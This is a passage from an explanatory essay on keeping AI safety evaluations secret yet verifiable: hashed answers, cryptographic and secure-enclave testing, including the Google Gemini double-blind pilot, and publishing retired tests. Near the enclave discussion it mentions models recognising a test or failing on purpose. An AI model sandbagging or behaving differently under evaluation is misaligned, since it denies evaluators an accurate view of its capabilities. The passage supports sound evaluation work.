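Bricman's *Hashmarks* proposal instead publishes the questions with a hash, or fingerprint, of each answer, while keeping the answers themselves secret. Anyone can test a model by hashing its answer and comparing the result with the published hash. This requires short answers with exactly one spelling, such as the standard name of a chemical. Because such answers can be guessed, Bricman suggests a slow hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core. Trying 10,000 likely chemicals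 would then take a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100. An attacker could finish even sooner by having a language model rank the likely answers. The method also makes the questions public, so it is unsuitable when the questions are themselves hazardous.

### Testing inside a locked computer

A more ambitious idea is to run the secret model on the secret questions inside a computer that neither side can look into. Cryptography alone can do this, but it is slow and requires a lot of data transfer. In Rajore and colleagues' measurements, Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, took 0.053 seconds per question of about 100 tokens on an ordinary machine and 12.3 seconds under encryption. The two sides also had to exchange nearly 39 gigabytes of data per question. At the same encrypted speed per token, one of AISI's 50-million-token runs would take 71 days.

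A secure enclave is much faster. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys the computer's owner cannot read. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check this fingerprint before they send in the model or the questions, so each knows what the software will do with its material. On the same test, the enclave took 0.054 seconds per question, about 1% longer than the ordinary machine.

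People have tried this twice for AI safety tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with AISI and Anthropic. The trial used no real secrets, since the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test had five rows of public biology data. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time.

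In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, in an enclave. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

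The protection was incomplete. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVERI accepted some of Google's code unseen because it was too difficult to rewrite in a form AVERI could inspect. Google also ran the cloud and the service that verified the enclave's signature. An enclave is supposed to protect users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test. An independent cloud and verifier would make the result more convincing.

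The trial also showed little about the hardest dangerous-capability evaluations. Flash-Lite is a small model that fits on a single chip, while the strongest models need many connected machines. The technical report gives no scores, so readers cannot judge the evaluation itself. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on such evaluations, which could help turn one-off agreements into a standard procedure.

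ARC-style puzzles and multiple-choice questions would be the most suitable tests to run in an enclave first. An agent that needs internet access or a large simulated network is harder to enclose, because every outside connection is a possible leak. An enclave also can't stop a model from recognising a test or failing on purpose.

### Publishing questions after they retire

Evaluators can also publish a test once they have stopped using it. Anyone could then look for mistakes and rerun the test on models that are still available. If the evaluators sealed the questions beforehand, anyone could also check that the published questions are the original ones. MathArena keeps the detailed results of its retired tests online, so outsiders can examine them.

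Evaluators could reasonably publish cyber tests after the software's makers have fixed the flaws and users have had time to update. They could release ordinary laboratory questions when a new version replaces them. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain unsafe even after models can provide them, so evaluators could never publish that part of a biology test. An auditor with the necessary clearance would have to check it instead.
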